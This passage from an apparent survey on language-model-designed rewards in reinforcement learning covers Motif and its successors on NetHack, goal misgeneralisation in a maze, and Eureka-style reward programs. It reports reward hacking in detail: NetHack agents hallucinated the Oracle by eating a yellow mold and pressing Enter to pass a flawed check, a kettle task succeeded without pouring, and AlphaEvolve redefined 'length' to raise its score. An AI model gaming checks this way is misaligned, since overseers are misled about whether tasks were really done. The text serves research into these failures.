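For example, suppose Llama prefers the message "You find a hidden passage" to "It's solid stone", but the untrained network gives them rewards of 0.2 and 0.5, respectively (all rewards here are invented). The predicted probability of Llama's choice is then 0.43, and the loss is 0.85. If training on this pair and many others changes the rewards to 3 for the passage and 1 for the stone, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

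If the average over all recorded messages is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1, rescaling turns these rewards into 1.5 and −0.5. If the median after rescaling is 0, walking into rock earns nothing, since −0.5 is below the median. The first hidden passage in a game earns 1.5, the second 1.5/8, or about 0.19, and the third 1.5/27, or about 0.06. The total never exceeds 1.81, however many passages the agent finds.

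With α₁ at 0.1, the first passage adds 0.15 to the total reward. When the task is to increase the game score, α₂ is also 0.1. When the task is to reach a particular place, success earns 50 and α₂ is 10, so reaching it adds 500. The intrinsic reward is tiny next to that, but it arrives throughout the game. An untrained agent may never receive the 500.

Dividing by the count was essential. Llama's preferences favoured picking up and using armour and weapons, as a human player's would, but the agent had no actions for using them in the score task. Without the division, agents got stuck in endless loops, trying to do things they couldn't do. Otherwise the method worked over a wide range of settings.

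Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold has a drawback. It removes noise from an imperfect labeller, but it also removes distinctions among low-ranked messages. Messages about kicking a kitten ranked near the bottom, and after the threshold they earn the same 0 as walking into rock. Although the labels rank harmful acts low, the final reward can only withhold a bonus for them, not penalize them.

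### What the agents achieved

Agents trained only on Motif's intrinsic reward reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. Adding the score to the intrinsic reward improved performance further. Established novelty rewards brought little or no benefit on this task. Klissarov and colleagues also tried giving every message a reward of 1 instead of using Llama's judgements, but this was not competitive with Motif, so the gain came from Llama's preferences and not just from rewarding the agent for finding messages.

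The score still influenced Motif indirectly, which makes the first result less paradoxical. The prompt instructed Llama to prefer agents that maximise the score, and the recorded messages came from agents trained on the score. Motif's agent was not rewarded for the score directly, but its reward reflected Llama's judgments of which events lead to a high score.

Other tasks reward the agent only for reaching a certain level of the dungeon. For the second level, Motif learned faster than an agent with a novelty reward but ended with a lower success rate. For the third and fourth levels, agents with only the task reward or with the novelty reward never succeeded, but Motif made substantial progress, even without the task reward.

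The hardest task was finding the Oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without copying human players. Motif succeeded in about 30 per cent of games, though mostly by an unintended route, examined in the next section.

Comparing pairs is one of several ways to get a reward from a language model. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) tested several on web tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and a simulated robot arm. Only the reward distilled from comparisons worked in all four. Asking the model to score each situation from 0 to 5 did nearly as well on the short web tasks but much worse on NetHack. Measuring similarity to a goal, as ELLM does, gave the worst results overall.

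When OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the actions itself, it matched the agents trained with distilled rewards only on the web tasks, even though those rewards came from less capable open models. This supports the assumption behind Motif that judging is easier than acting.

It is less clear that the comparisons themselves matter. Zheng and colleagues had a language model mark single NetHack messages as helpful or unhelpful, with four worked examples in the prompt, and trained a network to generalise from the answers. On these tasks, the resulting agents did about as well as agents trained on comparisons. But the tasks all take place early in the game, where the agent sees few different messages, and Zheng and colleagues expect comparisons to help more when the messages are more varied.

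Motif also depends on having suitable recordings. Its performance fell only slightly with about 100,000 pairs, or when no recorded game scored above 700, and collapsed only when a few tens of thousands of pairs remained. But Zheng and colleagues object that getting the recordings required training agents for a billion extra steps, using a score that gives frequent rewards. A designer whose task has no such score would have to find the messages some other way.

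### Labeller size and instructions

If Motif works by transferring knowledge, a labeller with more knowledge should produce better agents. Klissarov and colleagues found this with Llama 2. On the task of reaching the third level, success rose with each increase in the labeller's size, from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. On the Oracle task, the largest labeller was far more reliable than the other two.

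When Zheng and colleagues repeated Motif with the newer Llama 3.1, they found no significant difference between labellers with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on either the score or the Oracle task. Extra size seems to add little once a model can judge the messages from early in the game. The Llama 2 results therefore don't show that agents will keep improving as labellers get larger.

The labeller still needs some basic knowledge of the game. Before choosing one, Klissarov and colleagues asked candidate models about NetHack. Llama 2 70B described the game and its goal in detail, while FLAN-T5 XXL called it a first-person shooter.

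They also removed the hint about monsters, gold and stairs, so Llama had to infer what counts as good play. The agents still scored well, though they did considerably better with the hint. The version without the hint is better evidence that the common sense came from the language model and not from the person who wrote the prompt.

Changing the hint also steered the agents. In the table, each agent's result is relative to one trained without a hint.

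| Agent | Instruction to the labeller | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gold Collector | Prefer agents that maximise their gold | 106% more gold |
| Descender | Prefer agents that go down the dungeon | 17% more descents |
| Monster Slayer | Prefer agents that engage in combat | 150% more kills |

Each instruction also told Llama never to prefer certain other behaviour, which for the Monster Slayer included collecting any gold. Nobody had to write a new reward function or collect new human labels, but Llama had to label the pairs again for each agent.

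The Descender improved least, possibly because its reward favored some messages that have nothing to do with stairs. Compared with the version without a hint, the messages that rose most in its ranking included opening doors, which at least helps the agent explore each level, but also swapping places with a kitten and a notice that the moon is full.

The Monster Slayer's reward shows how easily an instruction can override Llama's default preferences. With the default prompt, messages about hurting a pet were among the least preferred, in line with how people usually treat pets. When the prompt said to favour combat, Llama ranked the message that asks the player to confirm an attack on the little dog higher than before.

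### Why the score makes agents dive

An agent trained on the score alone heads down the dungeon as fast as it can, because it earns points for each new level and finds more gold there. But deeper levels have more dangerous monsters, and Klissarov and colleagues report that the agent soon meets some that are too strong for its experience level. An agent trained on Motif's reward alone kills more monsters on the way, gains more experience and lives longer. An agent trained on both rewards first builds up its fighting skills and then uses them to go deeper. It dies sooner than the agent trained on Motif's reward alone but collects more gold and points.

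The score is myopic because it gives the agent points as soon as it descends but none for being ready to descend. An agent that dies early loses all the points it would have earned later, but that loss lies thousands of steps in the future. Suppose an agent can earn 50 points by descending now and dying soon after, or spend 3,000 steps getting stronger and then earn 500. With a discount factor γ of 0.999, the later points are worth about 25, so descending immediately looks better. With γ at 0.9999, they are worth about 370, so getting stronger first looks better.

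Unlike in the boat race, where raising γ made the agent circle forever, a sufficiently patient agent with enough experience could learn from NetHack's score that survival earns more points. But it would have to play many long games to learn this, and an agent that keeps diving rarely plays one. Motif's agent earned more points than the agent trained on the score, which confirms that the score-trained agent was far from the best it could do by its own reward. Motif's agent didn't have to wait for the later points, because Llama already favoured the events that prepare for them.

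The score also omits things that an agent wouldn't learn from it even by planning further ahead. Every player starts with a pet, which can help by fighting monsters and picking up objects. Killing the pet earns points and leaves more monsters for the agent to kill for points. Agents trained on the score killed their pet in 99.4 per cent of games, which most human players wouldn't do unless the game forced them to. Agents trained on Motif's reward killed it in 33.4 per cent of games, with wide variation between training runs, and still achieved a higher score.

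That is a large improvement from a prompt that did not mention pets, but the figure is still a third of the pets. The threshold may partly explain this, since it leaves the agent with no penalty for hurting its pet.

### A reward that looks ahead

Klissarov and colleagues argue that Motif's reward resembles a value function. The value V(s) of a situation s is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from that point on, so it depends on what is likely to follow, whereas a reward describes what has just happened. "The door opens." was among the messages that Motif's reward ranked highest. Opening a door achieves nothing in itself, but an experienced player knows that there may be something behind it.

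This makes learning easier, because the fewer steps there are between an action and its reward, the easier it is to tell which action led to it. An ordinary novelty reward comes when the agent sees the new room, and the agent has to learn by trial and error that opening the door led there. Motif rewards the agent as soon as it opens the door.

The 2024 study by Klissarov and colleagues tested the claim. In a small grid world where an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, the distilled reward rose at the key and at the door. An agent trained with this reward learned the task in a fraction of the steps needed by one rewarded only at the goal. In three other environments, they compared the distilled reward with the value functions of agents at different stages of training. The better the agent had become, the more closely its value function agreed with the distilled reward.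 The distilled reward also matched these value functions better than the environment's own reward did. In Wordle, it matched the value function of a nearly perfect player almost exactly.

So the labels appear to be based on a competent player who will make good use of an open door. They also depend on familiar rules, and they matched the true values very poorly when the researchers changed what Wordle's colours mean.

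The benefit of a good guess at future value can be put into a formula. Write h(s) for the guess. An agent can then train with a modified reward and a smaller discount factor:

new reward = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

new discount factor = λγ

where s′ is the next situation and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ at 1, nothing changes. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.9, the new discount factor is about 0.89, so the agent looks roughly 9 steps ahead instead of 100, and h stands in for the rest. If h equals the true value under the best policy, the best policy stays the same. If h is wrong, the agent may settle on a worse policy, because it no longer looks far enough ahead to correct the error. A short-sighted agent with a far-sighted guess can thus act as if it were far-sighted, as long as the guess is good.

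Motif adds its reward directly and leaves the discount factor unchanged instead of using this formula. It also doesn't use potential-based shaping, which would reward the agent for reaching a more promising situation and subtract that reward if the promise were lost. Motif's agent keeps the reward for opening a door even if it never goes through. Dividing by the count limits how often the agent can collect the reward for the same message, but nothing guarantees that the best policy for the combined reward is also the best for the task.

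## How the NetHack agents cheated, and what later versions changed (2023 to 2025)

Motif's agents completed the Oracle task in about 30 per cent of games but almost never left the first level of the dungeon, even though the Oracle lives somewhere between the fifth and ninth levels. The result had looked like the method's most impressive until Klissarov and colleagues watched the agents play.

The trick depended on how the game environment decides that an agent has succeeded. Facebook AI's *The NetHack Learning Environment to advance deep reinforcement learning* describes the task as reaching a landmark, and calls all seven of the environment's benchmark tasks "only proxy tasks". The task's program checks whether the character sees the Oracle's symbol on a square next to it, which normally means the agent has reached the Oracle. But NetHack characters can hallucinate, and a hallucinating character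 sees each monster as a random other one, so a different monster next to the agent can look like the Oracle and pass the check.

### An Oracle on the first level

The agents learned the following routine:

1. The agent stays on the first level and survives for thousands of steps until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse.
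3. Now hallucinating, it finds another monster and stands beside it without attacking, although it would normally fight.
4. The monster's appearance keeps changing. When it happens to look like the Oracle, the program declares the task complete and the agent receives its reward of 50.

The agent found this routine by trial and error. The language model had only compared pairs of messages before the agent's training began. Some of the steps did earn Motif's reward, though. The highest-ranked messages included several about killing weak monsters and two prompts about whether to eat a corpse on the floor.

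The researchers described the trick in a post, *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* (2023), and a reader who knew the game well doubted the odds. NetHack has about 385 kinds of monster, so each new appearance has about one chance in 385 of being the Oracle. The chance of seeing the Oracle at least once in n appearances is

1 − (1 − 1/385)ⁿ

To reach 30 per cent, the agent would have to stand next to a monster for about 137 turns, which a beginner's character would probably not survive. The reader wondered whether the program accepted any character drawn as @, a symbol the Oracle shares with about 80 others. If it did, standing next to a shopkeeper would be easier.

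One of the paper's lead authors looked again and confirmed that the program did check for the Oracle specifically, so the reader had the odds right. But the agent had learned to stand still and press Enter until the Oracle appeared. Pressing Enter changes the hallucination without any game time passing, so the monster never gets a turn to attack. By the formula, 1,000 presses would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

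The paper described this stage as hoping to survive the encounter. The researchers had worked out the scheme by watching the agent, but they missed the step that made it practical.

### Whether the sum of the rewards was to blame

Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition. Training an agent on either of two rewards alone leads to acceptable behaviour, but training it on their sum leads to unwanted behaviour.

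| Training reward | Behaviour | Oracle task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Learned nothing useful | Never |
| Motif's reward only | Explored, fought and survived | Never |
| Both | Stayed on the first level and hallucinated | About 30% of games |

This pattern has two possible explanations. Cheating could score fairly well on both rewards and so have the highest total, without being the best behaviour under either one. Or it could already be the best behaviour under the task reward, and the agent needed skills it learned from Motif's reward to discover it. The table below uses invented totals to show the difference.

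| Behaviour | Motif's reward | Task reward, if a compromise | Sum | Task reward, if a matter of skill | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays on without seeking the Oracle | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Travels to the real Oracle | 20 | 100 | 120 | 100 | 120 |
| Hallucinates the Oracle | 35 | 90 | 125 | 150 | 185 |

Cheating may be a compromise between the two rewards, in which case Motif's reward favours playing on, the task reward favours the journey, and only their sum favours hallucinating. It may instead be a matter of skill. The task reward would then favour hallucinating from the start, and an agent trained on that reward alone would fail to hallucinate only because it never survives long enough to learn how.

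The evidence suggests that Motif's reward led to the cheating by making the agent more skilled. The program gives the same reward of 50 for reaching a real Oracle or a hallucinated one, and the real one is much harder to reach. When Klissarov and colleagues later closed the loophole, the success rate fell, which suggests that agents of this ability earned more task reward by cheating than by travelling to the real Oracle. Once weighted, Motif's bonuses are also tiny next to the 500 for completing the task, so they can have little effect on which way of completing it scores higher. Klissarov and colleagues write that Motif's reward gives the agent new capabilities, which it can use to exploit the task reward.

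The name "misalignment by composition" is therefore a little misleading. The agent trained only on the task reward never earned any of it, so its harmless behaviour doesn't show what that reward encourages. Pan and colleagues' traffic agents similarly began to block the slip road only once their networks were large enough, whereas the NetHack agent's extra ability came from a second reward.

A direct test would be to take an agent that has learned to hallucinate and continue training it on the task reward alone. If it kept hallucinating, the compromise explanation would be hard to defend. Klissarov and colleagues do not report such a test. Under either explanation, a designer who tests each reward separately and finds no problem can't conclude that the combined reward is safe.

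### A reworded prompt and a corrected check

Klissarov and colleagues also rewrote the prompt for the labeller, Llama 2, without intending to change its meaning. The new version called the game texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked for a comment on uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show "improvement", where the old version had said "progress". Neither version mentioned the Oracle or hallucination. Agents trained with the new labels learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle instead of cheating.

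Both ways of completing the task give a reward of 500, and training strengthens whichever one the agent happens to succeed at. Small differences in the labels change the bonuses slightly, which may be enough to steer an agent towards the stairs early in training instead of keeping it on the first level. That would fit the skill explanation, although the experiment doesn't show how the change happened.

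Rewording the prompt is not a reliable fix, because nobody could have told from the two prompts which would produce the cheat. Testing them on another task wouldn't have helped either, since they led to about the same performance on the score task, whether or not the reward included the score.

Correcting the success check is more reliable. In a version of the task called oracle-sober, the agent succeeds only if it stands next to the Oracle while not hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards still succeeded, but less often than in the original task. They had therefore learned something about reaching the Oracle from Motif, but their 30 per cent success rate on the original task overstated how much. Klissarov and colleagues expect that naming the right branch of the dungeon in the prompt would raise the success rate.

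The correction took one extra condition, but somebody had to watch the games to know it was needed, because hallucinating the Oracle raises the success rate just as travelling to it does. This also affects the comparison of labellers, since the largest Llama 2 model had its clear lead on the original version of the task. Some of that lead may have come from agents that were better at cheating.

### Labelling while the agent plays

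Motif needed recordings of earlier agents that had trained on the game score. Zheng and colleagues removed this requirement with ONI, which collects labels while the agent trains. ONI sends the unlabeled messages the agent meets to Llama 3.1 8B, newest first. The game continues in the meantime, and the reward changes as labels arrive. ONI trains the reward network continuously only after the first 25,000 labels, to avoid overfitting to a few early ones.

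They compared three ways of turning labels into a reward:

| Version | Question for the language model | Reward for a message |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Is this message helpful? | 1 if this exact message has the label "helpful", otherwise 0 |
| Classification | Is this message helpful? | 1 if a network puts the chance of "helpful" above one half, otherwise 0 |
| Ranking | Which of these two messages is better? | A graded number from a network, as in Motif |

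All three then reduce the reward for repeated messages, as Motif does.

Classification matched Motif on the score and on reaching the third and fourth levels. It did worse than Motif on the Oracle task, but still did well. Lookup did almost as well as classification. Ranking did no better than classification, although it is the only version that can reward hundreds of gold pieces more than a handful. When the agents trained without any task reward, classification beat Motif on three of four measures of progress.

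The advantage of distillation was clearer when labels were scarce. With only 1 per cent of the labels, the lookup agents did much worse, while the classification agents did about as well as before. Running the language model on four times as many GPUs produced many more labels but no significant improvement, so many of the labels were probably redundant.

Ranking depends on which messages the system compares. When Zheng and colleagues stored each distinct message only once, which left about 70,000 messages, the agents failed to learn. The researchers suspect that the comparisons then included too few of the most common messages. For example, the blank message was only one of the 70,000, but it appears constantly during play, so an error in its reward affects the agent all the time.

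ONI makes the labels easier to obtain but does not address the cheat. Zheng and colleagues mention that earlier agents had hacked the Oracle task and say they include the task for completeness. They report no test of whether their own agents hallucinated, so ONI's lower success rate could mean that its agents were worse either at finding the Oracle or at cheating.

New labels probably wouldn't expose the trick anyway, because the language model is given only one or two messages at a time, and killing a mold or eating a corpse looks harmless in isolation. The reward of 50 comes from the game's own check, which the language model never evaluates.

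### One reward for each skill

*MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) dropped the task reward and replaced Motif's single distilled reward with five, one for each skill. The Discoverer explores the current level, the Descender looks for stairs down, the Ascender looks for stairs up, the Merchant deals with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to find out whether items are cursed.

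A person describes each skill in a sentence or two. Llama 3.1 70B then compares pairs of game situations according to that description, and a reward network learns from its answers. Unlike Motif's labeller, Llama receives not only the message but also the dungeon level, the character's experience level, and how these have changed over the past 100 steps. Without such statistics, performance fell to almost 30 per cent of its full level.

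A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, writes the code that decides during training when each skill may start and stop and which one runs next. Reinforcement learning trains the skills. When a user later describes a task in words, the same model writes a new program that switches between the finished skills, then tests and revises it up to three times, without any further training.

Each Motif agent in the table trained on a single distilled reward for its task. The agents in the last column trained on the task reward and the game score.

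| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif | Task reward and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines, a side branch | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Reach Delphi, the Oracle's level | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown, deeper in the Mines | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |

Giving Motif's labeller all the hints from MaestroMotif's prompts didn't help, so the gain came from dividing the work. The difference was largest on tasks with several stages. One required the agent to find the Mines, eat there after getting hungry, and then travel to Delphi. MaestroMotif did this in 7.9 per cent of games and Motif in none.

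The agent also had to learn the skills together. When it trained on each skill in separate games, it failed to learn most of them. When it trained on them all in the same game, it learned the basic skills first and used them to reach the shops and altars where it could practise the others.

All these tasks are from the early game. According to *Revisiting the NetHack Learning Environment*, no method has made significant progress towards completing NetHack, partly because the environment's interface prevents agents from accessing much of the game.

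MaestroMotif's agents can't learn to exploit a success check, because their training doesn't use one. Klissarov and colleagues also replaced the Oracle task with reaching Delphi, because a player can win without meeting the Oracle but has to pass through Delphi. The change also helps prevent cheating, since hallucinating on the first level doesn't move the agent to another level.

The skills could still exploit their own distilled rewards, and the paper doesn't report checking whether they did. Every prompt for the labeller includes the instruction to "categorically refuse to anger or displease your god", and the Merchant's adds a warning about stealing from stores. The paper doesn't explain these instructions, but they look like fixes for odd behaviour in earlier agents.

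### A mouse that learned the wrong goal

Even a correct reward doesn't guarantee that an agent learns the right goal. If the cheese in a maze is always in the upper right corner during training, a mouse that heads for the corner gets as much reward as one that heads for the cheese. When the cheese is moved, the mouse still navigates skilfully but goes to the corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It differs from the Oracle cheat because the reward is correct, but the agent has learned a different goal that coincided with it during training.

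Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model to correct such an agent partway through training. They placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, repeating the experiment with ten region sizes. After two thirds of the 75 million training steps, they paused training, showed OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo some of the agent's runs, and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80 per cent of the queries, the model pointed out that the cheese and its position were impossible to tell apart.

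They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere, recorded 158 runs and formed 1,800 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo compared text versions of the runs in each pair. It tended to prefer whichever run came second, so they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. A reward model learned from the results, and the agent finished its training in the original mazes with

new reward = λ × distilled reward + (1 − λ) × original reward

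With λ at 1, the agent uses only the distilled reward. It reached the cheese more often in new mazes for seven of the ten region sizes and equally often for the other three, and it performed no worse in the original mazes. The improvement was greatest at size 4. With λ at 0.5, the method made no difference for regions smaller than size 4, presumably because the original reward outweighed the occasional mild penalty for heading to the corner.

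At size 1, even λ = 1 had no effect. The agent had gone back to training in mazes where the cheese was always in the corner. Rewards for reaching the cheese and for reaching the corner were identical there, so no reward model could have distinguished them. Glazer and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to learn common sense from a single task.

The experiment assumes that the agent can visit the new mazes long enough to record its behaviour but can't train in them. Without that restriction, training in varied mazes would be the simpler solution.

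GPT-4 Turbo was mediocre at judging maze solutions and much worse at finding them. It could tell whether a path reached the cheese 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It solved only 10 per cent of the mazes itself, and the ones it solved all needed three moves or fewer. However, an ordinary program could check the paths perfectly.

Nait El Barj and Sautory did not look for tricks like the hallucinated Oracle. But they scored the finished agents on whether they reached the cheese in mazes they had not trained in, so an agent that earned high rewards from the reward model without reaching the cheese would have scored badly. The test varied only the cheese's position. The researchers did not address moving walls or fake cheeses, which GPT-4 Turbo's output had also warned about.

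## Language models that write the reward as program code (2023 to 2026)

GPT-4 Turbo misjudged some maze paths, though an ordinary program could check them perfectly. When a simulator already records everything that matters, a language model may be more useful for writing the reward function than for judging the results. Once written, the reward program can score runs without further queries to a language model, whereas Kwon and colleagues queried GPT-3 about every run.

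Suppose a user asks for a reward for bringing the fruit to the sofa, and the simulator records where the robot, its gripper, the fruit, the sofa and the cat are. A language model might write something like this invented program, which runs at every step:

```
def reward(robot, gripper, fruit, sofa, cat):
    reach   = exp(-distance(gripper, fruit))            # A
    holding = 1 if is_holding(gripper, fruit) else 0
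    deliver = holding * exp(-distance(fruit, sofa))     # B
    danger  = 1 if distance(robot, cat) < 0.5 else 0    # C
    return reach + 2*holding + 5*deliver - 10*danger    # D
```

The user mentioned only the fruit and the sofa, so the rest comes from the language model's common sense. Line A rewards moving the gripper towards the fruit, because the robot must reach it before carrying it. Line B rewards being near the sofa only while the robot holds the fruit. Line C sets a minimum distance of half a metre from the cat, and line D makes the penalty for going closer larger than any reward the robot can get in one step. A robot holding the fruit one metre from the sofa gets about 4.8 for that step, or −5.2 if it is next to the cat.

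The program also has a mistake that lets a robot earn a reward of 8 at every step by standing at the sofa and never letting go of the fruit, much as the racing boat kept earning points in its lagoon. But a programmer can find this mistake by reading a few lines of code.

### From an instruction to a program

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave the language model only a small part of the program to write. The reward is a weighted sum of ready-made terms:

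R = −Σ wᵢ nᵢ(rᵢ)

Each rᵢ is the gap between a quantity and its target, such as the robot's body height minus the desired height. The function nᵢ turns the gap into a penalty that is smallest when the gap is zero, and wᵢ is the penalty's weight. GPT-4 first describes the desired motion by filling in a template, then writes code that sets the targets and weights. A planner searches for actions that maximise this reward and updates its plan at every step, so the method needs no reinforcement learning and the user sees the result immediately.

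The tests covered 17 tasks on a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm with a hand. In one, the user says it is early morning and the robot should head towards the sun, so GPT-4 has to use the fact that the sun rises in the east. The system could do 90 per cent of the tasks, compared with 50 per cent when the language model wrote code that called ready-made skills. Having GPT-4 describe the motion first helped it use its background knowledge. Without that stage, it often rewarded an open drawer but not moving the hand to the handle.

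In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the whole reward program. The prompt contains the goal, an outline of the simulator's objects as Python code, useful functions and sometimes a working reward for a similar task. If the program crashes, GPT-4 receives the error message and tries again. This cut the share of faulty programs from 10 per cent to almost none. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, agents trained on these programs did about as well as, or better than, agents trained on rewards written by experts.

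After training, a user can watch a video of the agent and comment on it, and GPT-4 then revises the reward program. A four-legged robot instructed to lie down lay the wrong way up until a comment specified which side of the torso should be on top. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100 per cent when GPT-4 had started from an example program, but they helped less when it had started without one. Xie and colleagues wrote the comments themselves, based only on what an ordinary user would see.

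### Eureka's search

Experts rarely get a reward right the first time either. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92 per cent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89 per cent said the results were sub-optimal. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the trial and error:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that shows which quantities it records. It writes 16 reward programs.
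2. A separate agent trains on each program that runs.
3. A task metric written by a person scores the trained agents, and the program behind the best one survives.
4. GPT-4 receives that program and a record of how the metric and each part of the reward changed during training. It then writes 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues ran the five-round search five times for each task, training up to 400 agents per task.

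GPT-4 uses the record in step 4 to decide which part of the reward to change. In one task, two robot hands throw and catch an object, and the expert's reward included a term for the object's rotation. The term's value stayed at about 2.2 throughout training, so GPT-4 inferred that the agent was not learning from it and rewrote it. The success rate rose from 33 to 64 per cent. When GPT-4 received only the metric, without the record of each part, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

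Eureka beat the experts' rewards on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks, according to the paper. This figure appears to include ties, since the detailed results describe 24 of the 29 as equal or better. To compare tasks with different metrics, Ma and colleagues used

score = (Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|

where each term is the metric that agents reached when they trained on Eureka's reward, on the expert's reward ("human") or on the metric itself ("sparse"). If the three agents reach 5, 4 and 2, the score is 1.5, a 50 per cent improvement on the expert. The average improvement was 52 per cent, after they limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 so that a few extreme results would not dominate.

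The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka could test hundreds of programs against the same metric used for the comparison, and the results are from the best of its five searches.

### The metric still has to come from somewhere

Eureka looks for the reward program R that maximises F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy that results from training on R, and F is the task metric. F therefore serves as the true reward, but it is usually another proxy. For the task of pouring water from a kettle into a bucket, F is 1 if the kettle's spout is within 0.05 of the bucket and 0 otherwise, whether or not any water is poured. Starting from the expert's reward, Eureka wrote a program that raised the success rate on this task from 11 to 91 per cent. The program rewards gripping both handles and bringing the spout close to the bucket,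 but not pouring.

Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the metric with a person's comments. They tested this on a humanoid robot told to run as fast as possible, where the metric is how far it moves forward. GPT-4's first reward program made the robot squat-jump forward. After a comment asking for running, the robot waddled like a duck, and after another it hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then accidentally deleted the penalty for a low torso, and the person had to ask for it back. Ma and colleagues showed 20 students videos of the final robot trained with comments and of the one that scored best on the metric. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, although it ran a little slower.

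In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) had the language model write the metric too. The user describes the robot and the goal in words, and the model writes three evaluation programs that vote on which reward program is best. On five simulated tasks, the best of ten searches roughly matched the best of ten with Eureka, and did much better at opening a cabinet. But on every task, the average search with either method produced a reward worse than the simulator's default. Cardenoso and Caarls used GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model, and a stronger one might be more reliable.

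This still requires human judgement. Cardenoso and Caarls scored the final agents with metrics they had written themselves. The humanoid's metric was forward speed, so a robot that moved forward quickly by squat-jumping would have scored well.

Searching over programs can also exploit a metric directly. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to rewrite programs so that they score higher on a test written by the user. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), mathematicians using it often saw it raise its score without making progress. In one case it created a new type of list and redefined "length". Having a language model check the test for known loopholes beforehand helped, but new ones still appeared.

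Automatic checks on the reward can also depend on the metric. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) tested rules that diagnose a bad reward from the agent's success rate. The rules raised false alarms on walking and running tasks, which have no clear point of success.

### Watching the agent before editing the program

Eureka sends GPT-4 only numbers, so GPT-4 can't tell a robot that pushes a package to its destination from one that throws it there. In June 2026, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues added a vision-language model, which accepts images or video as well as text, in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*. Their system uses GPT-5 for every step, starting with dividing the instruction into subtasks and writing reward programs with a part for each subtask. After an agent has trained on each program, GPT-5 looks at images from its runs and scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, with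 a reason. The system keeps the program with the highest average score, and GPT-5 uses the reasons to revise the subtasks and the code.

In one task, a humanoid has to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. An early agent leaned on the package with its torso and pushed it all the way, which counted as a success. GPT-5 noticed that the hands barely touched the package and changed the reward for moving it forward to

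new forward reward = old forward reward × min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

If the contact values are 0.8 and 0.1, the agent now gets only a tenth of the old reward, so it has to use both hands.

In the main comparison, Eureka had the same language model and computing budget. "Alignment" in the table is a rating from 0 to 1 of how well the behaviour follows the instruction.

| Reward | Alignment, 12 tabletop tasks | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | Success, 4 humanoid tasks |
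|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 0.68 | 74% | 0.25 | 8% |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 87% | 0.47 | slightly above 42% |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 90% | 0.70 | 42% |

Visual analysis of the agent's behavior made little difference on the short tabletop tasks but a large one on the humanoid tasks, where an agent has more ways to succeed without behaving as intended. In a separate test on two tasks, adding this analysis raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82.

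GPT-4.1, rather than people, rated alignment from videos. The Reward Design Agent had already used a similar model to select its programs, which probably gave it an advantage over Eureka, and the ratings would miss any errors that both models make. The experts' rewards were also at a disadvantage because they had not been designed to follow the instructions for the humanoid tasks, which Lee and colleagues wrote because the benchmark had none.

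The method also needs many training runs. Its success rate in the two-task test was 100 per cent with eight programs per round but only 20 per cent with one. Rewards for different subtasks can conflict, as in a basketball task where the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it.

### Preferences about how a task is done

People often care about the order in which an agent does things, or want a rule to apply only during part of a task. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* that an ordinary reward function can't express some of these preferences, because it depends only on the current situation and action. For example, a robot might have to carry apples and eggs to the sink, alternating between them. Unless the simulator records what the robot delivered last, no formula can determine whether the next item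 should be an apple or an egg.

They had GPT-4o write two reward functions, which training adds to the existing task rewards:

- r_H(o⁻, s, o) rewards the choice of subtask o in situation s, after the previous subtask o⁻.
- r_L(s, o, a) rewards the action a while the agent is working on subtask o.

In the example, r_H can give a bonus for fetching an egg after an apple, and r_L can penalise the robot for going near a stool, but only while it is fetching or delivering an egg.

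The method has no metric for whether the agent follows the preference. It discards programs that don't run or that refer to unavailable variables. Of the rest, it keeps those whose agents still complete the task. Qian and colleagues compared it with a version in which GPT-4o wrote a single reward function. Each version produced 24 candidate rewards for each of three simulated settings.

| Setting and preference | Full compliance, one function | Full compliance, two functions | People's rating, one function | People's rating, two functions |
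|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue: deliver one type of supply before the next, and avoid danger zones while carrying | 12.5% | 69% | 3.46 | 4.64 |
| Household: alternate apples and eggs, and avoid the stool with eggs | 0% | 62.5% | not tested | not tested |
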